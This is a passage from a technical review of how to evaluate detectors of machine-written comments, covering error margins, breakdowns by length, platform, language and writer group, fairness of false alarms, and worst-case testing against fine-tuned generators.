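Every setting used the same articles, so it is better to compare two settings article by article and look at how much the ten differences vary. Two articles can be compared in the same way across the six settings. When comparing human recall on two articles, it is safest to assume 100 comments per article, because the six detectors labelled comments from nearly the same people. The results below are in percentage points and come from the matrices.

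| Comparison | Difference | Rough 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, FS-1 over CL-2 | 1.6 | ±2.7 |
| Machine recall, ZS-1 over FS-2 | 1.8 | ±5.3 |
| Machine recall, CL-2 over FS-2 | 6.0 | ±6.5 |
| Human recall, ZS-1 over CL-2 | 4.7 | ±2.4 |
| Human recall, FS-2 over CL-2 | 8.9 | ±3.3 |
| Machine recall, article 7 over article 1 | 17.0 | ±12.5 |
| Human recall, article 1 over article 9 | 12.7 | ±7.7 |
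| Human recall, article 7 over article 9 | 2.4 | ±9.6 |

The ranking of the settings by F1 doesn't hold up (with balanced classes, accuracy and macro-F1 are almost the same here), and neither does FS-2's position as the setting with the lowest machine recall. The table by setting shows how F1 and recall can rank the settings differently, but it doesn't show that few-shot comments are harder to detect.

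CL-2's low human recall does hold up against all five other settings, and so do the large gaps between articles. In every setting, the false alarm rate was between 9% and 20% on article 9 and at most 4% on article 1.

Even these margins are probably too narrow, because the ten detectors for a setting share most of their training comments, and a quirk in those comments would affect all of them. Articles 1, 7 and 9 also stand out because they have the most extreme results of the ten, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again.

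The machine comments also came in batches, and Tseng found clear differences in style between batches from the same prompt. In some, every comment had quotation marks or started with the same words, so 100 comments are closer to four or five samples than to 100. The standard correction divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between results within a batch. With batches of 25 and an assumed ρ of just 0.1, 100 comments count as 29, and the margin around a recall of 0.67 grows from ±9 to ±17 points. The third of comments that passed in CL-1 on article 1 could come largely from one or two odd batches.

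A similar test would benefit much more from adding articles than from adding comments per article. ZS-1's average has a standard error of 2.7 points. Doubling the comments on the same ten articles would reduce it only to 2.6, while spreading the original 1,000 comments over twenty articles would reduce it to about 2.0. A reliable figure for one topic requires several articles on that topic and several hundred comments. Even if the comments are independent, it takes about 385 to measure a recall of 0.90 to within three points.

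### The training cut-off

GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. Tseng and colleagues note that article 1, from January 2021, is the only one of the ten published before then. It also has the most misses, possibly because a generator writes more human-like comments about events covered in its training data.

One article isn't enough to support that, because Article 1 differs from the others in subject and readers as well as date, and any of these could matter. Article 5, which has the second-highest miss rate, appeared more than a year after the cut-off.

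The breakdown by prompt also fits the explanation badly. If knowledge from training made the difference, it should show most clearly in the zero-shot settings, where GPT-3.5 had only the title to go on. Yet there the detectors caught 91% and 90% of the comments on article 1, within two points of their average on the other nine articles. FS-2 was nearly as close, at 88% against 91%. The whole shortfall comes from the other three settings:

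| Setting | Machine recall, article 1 | Average of the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FS-1 | 74% | 95% |
| CL-1 | 67% | 95% |
| CL-2 | 77% | 99% |

Two of these are context settings, in which the prompt supplied the article's introduction, so GPT-3.5 needed less information from its training data. A proper test would need several articles from each side of the cut-off, preferably on matched subjects. Tseng suggests a similar experiment as future work.

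### Vocabulary and individual mistakes

Tseng and colleagues also compared how varied the vocabulary was. They pooled about 100 comments at a time and calculated the corrected type-token ratio, *t* / √(2*n*), where *t* is the number of different words and *n* the total number of words. The human comments averaged 13.2 and the machine comments 8.4. In a pool of 5,000 words, that would be about 1,320 different words against 840. The lowest human figure, 10.6, is above the highest machine figure, 10.2. The few-shot settings came slightly closer to the human level than the others.

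The difference is large and consistent, but part of it may come from the comparison itself. One hundred readers wrote the human pool, while each machine pool came from a single persona, and one person writing a hundred comments on the same topic would probably repeat himself too. A detector also classifies one comment at a time, so it can't use the variety of the pool directly. Article 4 had the smallest gap in vocabulary and the second-highest F1.

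The individual mistakes show more about what the detectors had learned. To explain them, Tseng and colleagues used SHAP, which works roughly by hiding tokens and measuring how the score changes.

One of the machine-written comments the classifier missed was about the curfew, written by GPT-3.5 as persona 1. The commenter is a keen tennis player who can already see the season ending and asks why sport and culture have to suffer so much. The Dutch text even misspells the word for "tennis player". As the persona was intended to do, the personal complaint in the first two sentences pushed the score towards "human", while the more formal question at the end hardly did.

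The false alarm is a human comment on the invasion of Ukraine. Its writer is sad that the world is slipping away and can't even manage a dialogue, and worries about their children's future. Nearly every token pushed the prediction towards "machine", including most of the sentence about the children, although a personal detail counted towards "human" in the other case.

Tseng suggests that the detector associated the children with persona 1, the father of two. That seems unlikely, because this detector was trained in setting CL-2 on comments by persona 2, whose description mentions no children. The comment's calm and rather formal tone, which Tseng also points out, is a more likely explanation. Most of the machine comments were measured and factual, even when the prompt included human examples. A person who writes that way is more likely to be flagged by mistake, although one comment isn't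 enough to tell how much more likely.

### How well the study's conclusion holds up

Tseng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned detectors easily distinguish GPT-3.5's comments from human ones, and that no prompt was clearly better than the others at producing comments that evade detection.

The first half is right about GPT-3.5, since a detector that catches 92.6% of machine comments and flags 7.4% of human ones has found a real difference between the two. But "easily" is too strong for moderation, because the detector would wrongly flag one human commenter in fourteen, and one in seven under article 9. These results also come from detectors trained on the same prompt and persona.

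The second half is right about F1, but ten articles are too few to rule out a useful difference. The margins for machine recall are five or six points on either side, so the study could easily have missed a prompt that let an extra 4% of comments through. Pagan and colleagues later added example replies to their prompts and found an effect of about that size. They used ten replies by the same user, whereas Tseng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the four most-liked comments under the article.

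Personas made little difference in either study. Pagan and colleagues found that adding a description of the user either barely changed how detectable replies were or made them slightly easier to detect. Tseng measured word overlap between zero-shot comments on article 1 and found that a comment's closest match was about as similar whether it came from the same persona or the other one (0.28 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1). Both of Tseng's personas were sociable people who liked sport, so a sharper contrast might have had more effect.

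Later studies of comments by newer generators mostly support the first conclusion, provided the detector was trained on similar comments. The Korean detector of Go and colleagues did even better than RobBERT. Their raters judged 33% of the machine comments and 50% of the human ones to be biased, which fits the measured tone of GPT-3.5's Dutch comments. Another Korean study, *대규모 언어모델(LLM) 기반 AI 댓글 탐지* (roughly, "Detecting AI comments based on large language models"), fine-tuned an encoder to separate human comments on the 2022 presidential election from comments by GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The encoder was over 99% accurate, but accuracy is also an average and could hide an article like number 1 or number 9.

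The results are less clear-cut for replies on X. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* had a classifier sort replies into three groups: human, written by a prompted Qwen3 8B, and written by a fine-tuned version of the same model, which was much harder to tell from people. The best combination of features had an average F1 of 0.73 in German and 0.70 in English. Here, too, the average describes none of the groups very well. F1 was 0.83 in German and 0.80 in English for the prompted replies, but 0.67 and 0.65 for the human ones.

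Detectors not trained on matching comments have done worse on newer generators. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments of 120 to 300 words. Its AUROC was 0.794 for GPT-4o, 0.664 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.585 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.552 for GLM-5.2, where 0.5 is chance. A second detector scored higher, but its AUROC fell in the same order, from 0.939 to 0.698. A detector fine-tuned on GLM-5.2's comments might still separate them from human ones, as with GPT-4o's tweets.

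## Breaking results down by length, platform, language and writer

The Dutch study found very different errors in comments under different articles. A builder can also divide a test set by length, platform, language or writer, which may expose weaknesses that the average hides. Each division may also suggest a weakness that isn't there, because the groups usually differ in other ways too.

### Length and the changing machine share

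XDAC, the Korean detector by Go and colleagues, had its lowest F1 on comments of fewer than six words. But only about 21% of those comments were machine-written, compared with 64% of medium comments and 55% of long ones, because people write many very short comments and the generators wrote few.

The table separates the two effects. The first figure in each cell is the published F1. The figure in brackets, which is not from the paper, is the F1 the detector would get if its recall for each class were the same at every length and only the machine share changed. Log-likelihood is a simple statistical method that measures how predictable a text is to a language model.

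| Detector | Over 12 words | 6 to 12 words | Under 6 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XDAC | 99.1 (98.6) | 98.9 (98.9) | 94.1 (95.0) |
| KcBERT, fine-tuned | 95.1 (95.4) | 96.8 (95.6) | 93.5 (93.7) |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 99.3 (98.4) | 98.9 (98.7) | 91.4 (95.2) |
| GPT-4o, 100 examples | 74.4 (66.9) | 66.7 (67.2) | 43.4 (63.1) |
| Log-likelihood | 76.8 (77.9) | 79.7 (79.9) | 64.6 (61.7) |

For XDAC on short comments, the class mix explains everything except the gap between 94.1 and 95.0. If the lengths of the machine comments follow a bell curve with the published mean and spread, about 400 of the 5,000 in the test set have fewer than six words. The gap would then be about eight extra mistakes among roughly 1,900 comments, which could easily be chance.

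Log-likelihood's score fell 15 points from medium to short comments, but the mix alone would have lowered it by 18. Both versions of GPT-4o, by contrast, scored well below the bracketed figure on short comments, so they probably do have trouble with them.

Even when broken down by length, F1 doesn't show whether a classifier is missing more machine-written comments or falsely flagging more human ones. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, a score of 91.4 is equally consistent with a miss rate that rose from 1.3% to 8.6% while false alarms stayed the same, and a false alarm rate that doubled from 2.3% to 4.6% while misses stayed the same. Recall for each class at each length would show which error increased, and anyone could calculate it for XDAC because the model and the test comments are public.

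Other evidence also suggests that short comments contain less information about their source. Go and colleagues also trained a version of XDAC to identify which family of models, such as GPT or Llama, wrote a machine comment. Its F1 was 86.8% on long comments, 83.8% on medium ones and 76.4% on short ones. The test set for this task had no human comments, so a change in the proportion of human comments can't explain the drop, although the mix of generators may have varied with length.

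### Platforms and languages in MultiSocial

Text length matters less than one might expect in MultiSocial, a benchmark by Macko and colleagues with 472,097 texts in 22 languages from five platforms and seven generators. Detectors did best on Discord, which had the shortest texts (a median of 9 words), and worse on Twitter and WhatsApp (a median of 18 words).

Gab, a network with a reputation for hate speech, was the hardest platform for the detectors. Five statistical methods had an average AUROC of 0.88 on Discord and 0.69 on Gab. Fine-tuning on all the platforms reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. The fine-tuned mDeBERTa, for example, scored 0.98 on Discord, 0.91 on Gab and 0.96 on each of the others. This means that it rated the human text as more likely to be machine-written in 9% of human-machine pairs on Gab and 2% on Discord. Macko and colleagues suggest that toxic language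 makes Gab harder, but they didn't test this.

A detector can also do worse on a combination of platform and generator than on either one alone. mDeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.954 on the whole test set and 0.90 on texts by Gemini, a generator absent from its training data. On Gemini's Gab texts, its AUROC was only 0.80. Separate tables by platform and by generator would not have shown a figure that low.

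The fine-tuned detectors did well in most languages. All seven had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in Hungarian. The weakest results were in Scottish Gaelic, where AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, followed by Slovenian and Irish. None of these three languages was in the training data. But there were only 219 Scottish Gaelic test texts, of which about 30 were human. With a sample this small, an AUROC of 0.78 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.07.

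Slovenian had more than 3,000 test texts, so sample size isn't the problem there. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, scored 0.91 in Slovenian and 0.96 in Slovak, which was also missing from the training data. It looks as if Slovenian is harder, but 62% of the Slovenian texts came from Gab and 74% of the Slovak ones from Telegram. Splitting both languages by platform changes the picture:

| XLM-RoBERTa | Gab | Telegram | All platforms |
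| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slovenian | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Slovak | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

All seven fine-tuned detectors did better in Slovenian than in Slovak on Telegram but worse on Gab, so which language is harder depends on the platform. Some of the Gab texts labelled Slovenian may be in other languages, because Macko and colleagues identified languages with software, which makes mistakes on short, ungrammatical posts. Ukrainian is a clearer case of a hard language. The detectors scored only 0.90 to 0.96 on it, even though it was in the training data and nine in ten of its test texts came from Telegram.

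A detector trained in one language loses accuracy in others. Macko and colleagues trained seven detectors on English Telegram posts and got an average AUROC of 0.96 in English, 0.81 in Arabic and 0.73 in Chinese. When they used the same number of posts but divided them between English, Spanish and Russian, the average rose to 0.89 in Arabic and 0.86 in Chinese, while the English average fell by only 0.01. A builder with a fixed budget for a multilingual site is therefore better off collecting training posts in several languages, even if those don't include every language on the site.

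### Training on one platform and testing on another

Macko and colleagues also trained detectors on one platform at a time, using English and Spanish texts. The table shows the average AUROC of the seven detectors.

| Trained on | Discord | Gab | Telegram | Twitter | WhatsApp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discord | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gab | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
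| Telegram | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Twitter | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| WhatsApp | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| All five | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Discord comments were the easiest to classify, but detectors trained on them did worst on other platforms. These detectors scored 0.98 on Discord and 0.82 on Twitter. Perhaps Discord's machine texts have some obvious feature that is enough to classify them, so the detectors learn little else. A builder who tested only on Discord would see the high score and not know about the drop.

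Telegram was the best single platform to train on. Macko and colleagues think this may be because its texts vary more in length and form. Training on a mixture of all five platforms did about equally well, and the differences were not statistically significant. The mixture is the safer choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which platform will transfer well.

### An AUROC of 0.955 and a macro-F1 of 0.784

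These breakdowns use AUROC, which makes a detector look more accurate than a moderator would find it. On the whole MultiSocial test set, XLM-RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.955 but a macro-F1 of only 0.784 when the threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate.

One difference between AUROC and macro-F1 is the threshold. AUROC averages over all false alarm rates, while the macro-F1 applies to a single low one. If the false alarm rate on the test data really was 5%, a macro-F1 of 0.784 implies that the classifier caught about 86% of the machine-written comments.

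The test set also lowers the average F1, because it has seven machine texts for every human one. Out of every 1,000 human texts, the detector correctly labels 950 as human and wrongly flags 50. Out of the corresponding 7,000 machine texts, it catches about 6,010 and misses about 990. So it labels about 1,940 texts as human, and more than half of them are machine-written. F1 is 0.92 for the machine class but only 0.65 for the human class, and the average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.784. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the same error rates would give a macro-F1 of 0.90.

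AUROC has another drawback for comparing groups. It measures how well a detector ranks texts *within* a group, while a site normally applies one threshold to everybody. If every Gab text, human or machine, scored 0.2 higher, the ranking within Gab and its AUROC would stay the same, but the detector would flag more of Gab's human users. Two languages with equal AUROCs can therefore have very different false alarm rates. Macko and colleagues' breakdowns can't show whether this happened, because they contain only AUROCs.

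### Writers whom detectors flag more often

The best-known evidence of unequal false alarms concerns people who write in English as a second language. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven widely used detectors misclassified 61.3% of essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) cites this figure and a 2026 evaluation by Hadra and colleagues that found a similar pattern among learners of English. The usual explanation is that learners use common words and familiar constructions, which make their writing predictable, and many detectors treat predictable text as machine-written.

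Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, disputed that this applied to its product. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), the company assessed its own detector and reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. That may reassure universities, but it doesn't help people who moderate comments, because nearly all comments are shorter than that.

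In December 2025, *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) reported a much larger test. The three work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly. They collected human texts from 41 groups of writers and kinds of text, had GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrite each one, and ran four public detectors on the resulting 208,166 pairs at the default thresholds. All four had lower recall for English learners than for other students. Desklib, the most accurate of the four on student essays, had a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for other students. With about 4,000 texts in each group, chance can't explain a gap of that size.

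It is unclear whether this is recall for human or machine text. Basu and colleagues write that they evaluated the detectors only on human texts and that low recall means wrongly flagging people, which would make it human recall. But their precision figures take many values between 0 and 1, which a test on human texts alone can't produce. Elsewhere they describe high precision as reliability in identifying AI text, which would mean the recall is for machine text.

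The choice matters a great deal. If a test has equal numbers of both classes, precision *P* and recall *R* for one class also give the share of the *other* class that wrongly gets the same label, which is *R*(1 − *P*) / *P*. Desklib's precision was 0.97 for learners and 0.99 for the other students, so its false alarm rates would be:

| Meaning of "recall" | English learners | Other students |
| --- | --- | --- |
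| Human recall | 23% | 15% |
| Machine recall | about 2% | about 1% |

Learners fare worse under either interpretation, but a false alarm rate of 23% would make the detector unsuitable for most purposes, while 2% might be acceptable.

Other rows make the table even harder to interpret. Radar, another detector, has a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.32 on Standard American English. If the two classes were the same size, Radar would have had to mislabel 153% of the negative class, which is impossible. Either the classes weren't equal in that group or the figures contain a mistake. Until someone publishes the counts, the benchmark is better evidence that the groups differ than of how much they differ.

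Comparisons across its datasets are even less reliable. Desklib's F1 is around 0.9 for student essays and 0.27 for African American English, but the essays are long and the dialect texts are short social media posts. As with Slovenian on Gab, the source of the texts changes along with the group. African American students, who wrote the same kind of essay as everyone else, had slightly higher recall than white students (0.87 against 0.86), so the low score for the dialect texts can't be attributed to who wrote them.

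Chambers and Kelley's study is smaller in scope but easier to interpret. Autistic people had reported that others often mistook their writing for a chatbot's. To test whether a detector made the same mistake, Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 Reddit posts, one per user. Some came from 13 forums for autistic people and the rest from 12 popular forums with similar personal stories and requests for advice. OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

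The posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so length might have explained the gap. Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on the 33,216 posts of more than 300 words, cutting each to 300 words. The rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, so the gap did not shrink. Predictability doesn't seem to explain it either, since the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable.

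The difference is real but small, at four or five extra false alarms per 1,000 posts. In a statistical model that accounts for length and several other features, the odds of a post being flagged were 25% higher for the autism forums, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 42%. The forum is also only a rough guide to whether a writer is autistic. If a fifth of the posts in each set came from the other group, the measured gap would be only 60% of the true one, so a measured gap of 0.4 percentage points would mean a true gap of about 0.7.

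The choice of detector is a more serious limitation. The detector was built for GPT-2 and is out of date, and Chambers and Kelley did not measure how many machine posts it catches. It flagged fewer than 2% of posts, which limits how large a gap between groups could be. A stricter or more modern detector could treat autistic writers better or worse.

None of these studies tested a detector fine-tuned on comments from the site where it would run. Such a detector may rely less on how predictable the text is, but it can have its own biases. For example, XDAC learned to treat laughter and repeated characters as signs of human writing, so it may more often mistake formal human writing for machine text.

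### Why some groups may be hard for every detector

Unequal false alarms can come from a poor detector, which a builder can improve, or from the writing itself. Garland shows how the writing can cause them, using a short piece of algebra about university essays that applies equally well to comments.

For any detector, machine recall minus the false alarm rate can't exceed the total variation distance between human and machine texts, the largest gap that any rule could achieve. Garland applies this limit to one group of writers at a time. Pool everything the group writes and call the distance between that pool and the machine texts *D*. The group's average false alarm rate *f* is the chance that the detector flags a random text from the pool, so *r* − *f* can be at most *D*. Rearranged, this gives

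*f* ≥ *r* − *D*

In an invented example, a detector catches 90% of machine comments. For most commenters *D* is 0.97, so the bound is negative and uninformative. For one group, perhaps people who write carefully in a second language, *D* is 0.80. The detector must then wrongly flag at least 10% of their comments, however good it is. To bring that down to 2%, the site would have to raise the threshold until the detector caught no more than 82% of machine comments.

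An average can hide a high false alarm rate for one group of writers. If the group writes 5% of the human comments and has a false alarm rate of 10%, while everyone else has a rate of 1%, the overall rate is 1.45%.

The bound holds when the detector sees only the text of one comment, the same threshold applies to everyone, and the machine comments are the same for every group compared. It also applies to only one task at a time. Garland expects more overlap when the task leaves little freedom, as in summarising an article, than when people write about their own experience. This suggests that a comment like "Great article, thank you" is harder to classify than a story about the commenter's own landlord.

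A group's pooled writing can be closer to machine text than a typical member's writing is. A detector with access to a person's earlier comments could therefore do better than the bound for the pooled writing suggests. Garland similarly recommends that universities compare a student's essay with their previous work.

The weak point of the argument is *D*, which nobody has measured for any group of writers. A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower limit for *D*, and the bound requires an upper one. Garland acknowledges this difficulty but still treats the 61.3% figure as a sign that many learners write like a language model. The figure doesn't establish that, because the seven detectors may have flagged learners because they were trained on too little learner writing. Fine-tuning can greatly improve a poor detector, as Dawkins and colleagues found with GPT-4o's tweets, so a builder should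 try adding learner writing to the training set before concluding that a classifier can't work for this group.

### How to report results by group

Garland recommends skipping *D* and directly measuring each group's false alarm rate on texts that people in the group are known to have written. This is good advice for comments too, but the results depend on a few decisions the builder should make before running the detector.

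The main decision is which groups to compare. It is better to write down the groups, the length cut-offs and the minimum number of comments in each group before seeing the results, because someone who tries many length bands and language groupings afterwards will find a split that makes the detector look unfair, or one that makes it look fine. One way to form writer groups is to pay people with different first languages to write comments under supervision. Guessing the group from a username or forum is cheaper, but every wrong guess makes the measured difference between groups smaller.

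The builder should report each group's human recall, machine recall and the counts used to calculate them. Machine comments don't belong to any writer group, so the builder can report one machine recall for all writer groups at the same threshold and topic. A second machine recall figure, for comments that imitate a group's style, is useful if its label makes clear that no member of the group wrote them.

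Percentages also need intervals. The simple margin used for the Dutch results can extend below zero when errors are rare, so the Wilson interval is a better choice. For an error rate *p* among *n* comments, it is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose the detector flags 12 of 600 comments by native speakers and 12 of 200 by non-native speakers:

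| Group | Flagged | False alarm rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 12 of 600 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.5% |
| Non-native speakers | 12 of 200 | 6.0% | 3.5% to 10.2% |

These intervals are reliable only if the comments are independent. Ten comments by one person provide less evidence than ten by different people, which is a good reason to sample one comment per writer, as Chambers and Kelley did.

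If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 0.4% of the time (a p-value of 0.004). That is strong evidence if this was the only comparison. But if the builder makes 20 independent comparisons and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the limit to 0.0025, so the gap in the example no longer passes.

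Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Basu and colleagues report 164 recall figures, one for each of 41 groups with each of four detectors. Their table has no intervals, so a reader can't tell which of the smaller differences are due to chance.

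A gap that fails the corrected test may still be real. In the example, the interval for non-native speakers reaches 10.2%, so it makes sense to collect more of their comments and test again. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false alarm rates of 2% and 4%, a single comparison needs about 1,140 human-written comments per group. With Bonferroni's correction for 20 comparisons, each needs about 2,170 per group. Few sites will have that many verified comments from every group, which is a reason to compare only a few important groups.

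The builder should check whether a difference in error rates between groups of writers comes from the length or topic of their comments. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 6% of short comments and 2% of long ones, whoever writes them. If 60% of one group's comments are short and only 20% of another's are, their false alarm rates will be 4.4% and 2.8%. This gap would disappear if the builder compared comments of equal length, so improving the detector on short comments would help. The first group would still be falsely accused more often on the live site, so the report should also give the unadjusted rates.

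## Testing against the hardest generators

Someone who posts machine-written comments can try several generators and keep the one whose comments the detector misses. A claim that machine-written comments are detectable therefore has to hold in the worst realistic setting, and an average over the settings a tester picked doesn't show that it does.

### Why an average gives no guarantee

A setting is one combination of generator, prompt, topic and platform. Let *r*(*s*) be a detector's machine recall in setting *s*. A tester who averages over several settings gives each one a weight *w*(*s*), usually the same for all:

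average recall = Σ *w*(*s*) × *r*(*s*)

On a live site, the posters determine the weights, and a campaign can use one setting for all its comments. Recall for any mix can't fall below the minimum of *r*(*s*) over the settings available to them, so only that minimum works as a guarantee. The setting with the lowest recall is the worst-case setting. For false alarms, the builder looks for the topic or group of writers with the highest rate.

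The guarantee also assumes one detector with one threshold for every setting, because the site doesn't know which generator wrote a comment.

### Fine-tuned tweet generators

Dawkins and colleagues studied a poster who puts modest effort into this choice. They started with 11,000 human tweets, 1,000 on each of eleven topics: climate change, abortion, feminism, refugees and migrants, data privacy, COVID-19, the Women's March, MAGA, #MeToo, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They fine-tuned each of four base generators twice, once on 800 and once on 2,000 real tweets about random subjects. The four base generators and eight fine-tuned versions then produced 505,159 machine posts.

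For each combination of generator and prompt, they fine-tuned a RoBERTa detector on matching posts, usually 6,000 from each class, and tested it on the rest. These are the accuracies for the topic-and-stance prompt:

| Generator | Base | Fine-tuned on 800 tweets | Fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.0% | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.2% | 83.7% | 80.3% |
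| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 72.3% | 71.6% |

GPT-4o was the easiest of the four to detect before fine-tuning and the hardest afterwards. A tester who chose the hardest base model for a stress test would have picked Llama-3.2-1B, whose fine-tuned versions are the easiest to detect.

The base generators also wrote paraphrases and variations on an example, which brings the total to 28 settings. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each setting.

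| Generators | Settings | Mean accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Mean machine recall at 1% false alarms | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 20 | 94.1% | 86.7% | 79.2% | 28.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 78.7% | 71.6% | 26.1% | 12.2% |
| All | 28 | 89.7% | 71.6% | 64.0% | 12.2% |

The overall mean reaches 89.7% largely because 20 of the 28 settings use a base generator. Adding 38 settings with 99% accuracy would raise the mean above 95% without improving any detector, and the minimum would still be 71.6%.

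Recall with false alarms held to 1% is closer to what a moderator needs, and it is much lower than accuracy. It also ranks the settings differently. The detector was 86.7% accurate on GPT-4o's variations on an example, one point higher than on posts from Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on 800 tweets, but it caught only 28.7% of the GPT-4o posts and 43.2% of the Llama posts at that false alarm rate.

Off-the-shelf detectors did even worse. At a 1% false alarm rate, GPTZero caught 85.8% of the topic-and-stance posts from base GPT-4o but only 0.5% of those from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, so it flagged human posts at a higher rate than the fine-tuned model's posts.

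Even the 71.6% is a favorable figure, because the detector had trained on posts by the same generator and the figure is an average over eleven topics, some of which may be harder than others.

### Detectors trained on another generator

A poster who fine-tunes a generator has no reason to publish it, so someone building a detector usually can't collect posts from that generator. To see how much this matters, Dawkins and colleagues trained twelve detectors, one for each of twelve generators, and tested each detector on posts from all twelve generators.

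Detectors trained on a base generator were only 50% to 56% accurate on the fine-tuned ones. On a balanced test set, machine recall equals 2 × accuracy − human recall. The detector trained on base GPT-4o was 99.6% accurate when tested on the same generator, so its human recall was at least 99.2%. It was 50.5% accurate on the GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, so if its human recall stayed the same, it caught only 1 to 2% of that generator's posts.

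Training a detector on text from a close relative of the generator helped, but less than training it on text from the generator itself. Each fine-tuned model had two versions, which differed only in how many tweets they had learned from. Detectors trained on one version and tested on the other averaged 71.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% when trained and tested on the same version.

The table shows five of the twelve detectors, with means and minimums calculated from the published matrix.

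| Detector trained on posts by | Accuracy on that generator | Mean over all 12 | Lowest of the 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, base | 99.6% | 65.8% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 99.6% | 66.5% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 800 tweets | 86.4% | 71.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o, 800 tweets | 75.1% | 73.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o, 2,000 tweets | 71.9% | 68.3% | 57.9% |

The two detectors with nearly perfect scores on their own generator have the lowest minimum scores. The detector trained on GPT-4o with 800 tweets has a mediocre score on its own test set, but its minimum of 68.1% is the highest of the twelve (another detector comes within 0.2 points). Training on a hard generator isn't enough, though. The last detector in the table did worst on base Llama-3-8B, whose output an ordinary detector catches almost every time. A builder should therefore train on both base and fine-tuned generators, but these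 detectors each trained on a single generator, so the results don't show how much a mixture would help.

Statistical detectors have a similar problem. Fast-DetectGPT needs word probabilities from a language model, ideally the one that generated the text. Dawkins and colleagues tried seven substitute models on text from the two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, and the AUROC never exceeded 0.56.

They conclude that these methods can't feasibly detect comments from a private fine-tuned generator. That seems right for moderating single posts, but most of the loss comes from fine-tuning the generator, which lowers accuracy from over 99% to about 79% even when the detector has matching training data. Not having the exact generator lowers accuracy by roughly another seven points, provided that the detector's builder can train on output from a closely related one.

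### Human readers

Dawkins and colleagues also recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to see whether human readers would notice something the software missed. Each person labelled 30 tweets, half of them written by humans. Two of the machine tweets contained obvious leftover chatbot text, and the team discarded the answers of the 94 people who labelled either one as human. The other participants correctly labelled 61.2% of the remaining tweets when the machine tweets came from base GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from the version fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets.

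The second figure is even weaker than it looks. Excluding the two check tweets, each participant labeled 15 human and 13 machine tweets, so answering "human" every time would score 53.6%. Participants said they looked for formal language, correct grammar and too many emojis, but these cues misled them once the generator was fine-tuned. More than a third of the recruits failed an easy check, however, so experienced moderators might do better.

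### Unfamiliar model families

A poster can use a generator that the detector hasn't seen without fine-tuning anything. Thorat and Yang (2024), in *Which LLMs are Difficult to Detect*, trained detectors on opinion posts from the Reddit forum Change My View, using one generator for each detector. Those trained on OpenAI's models had an average AUROC of 0.976 on text from OpenAI's models and 0.599 on text from Llama models. A detector trained on all 27 generators averaged 0.988 across them. That is a good argument for a varied training set, but it doesn't measure how well the detector works on generators outside that set.

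The best generator to train on differed between studies. In Thorat and Yang's study of student essays, a detector trained on GPT-4o had an AUROC of at least 0.977 on every other generator, while one trained on Llama-2-13B scored only 0.556 on GPT-4o. In the tweet study, training on Llama-3.2-1B worked better than training on either GPT model.

Newer generators show the same unevenness. The detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) looks at how a text moves from one sentence to the next. On generators that were new to it, its accuracy was 92.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 89.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68.9% for GPT-5. The mean of 83.5% describes none of the three. If the GPT-5 test set was balanced and the detector's reported false alarm rate of 0.66% applies there, it caught about 38% of GPT-5's texts. Adding GPT-5 to the training data helped but didn't fully solve the problem.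 (A one-sentence comment has no such transitions, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to comments directly.)

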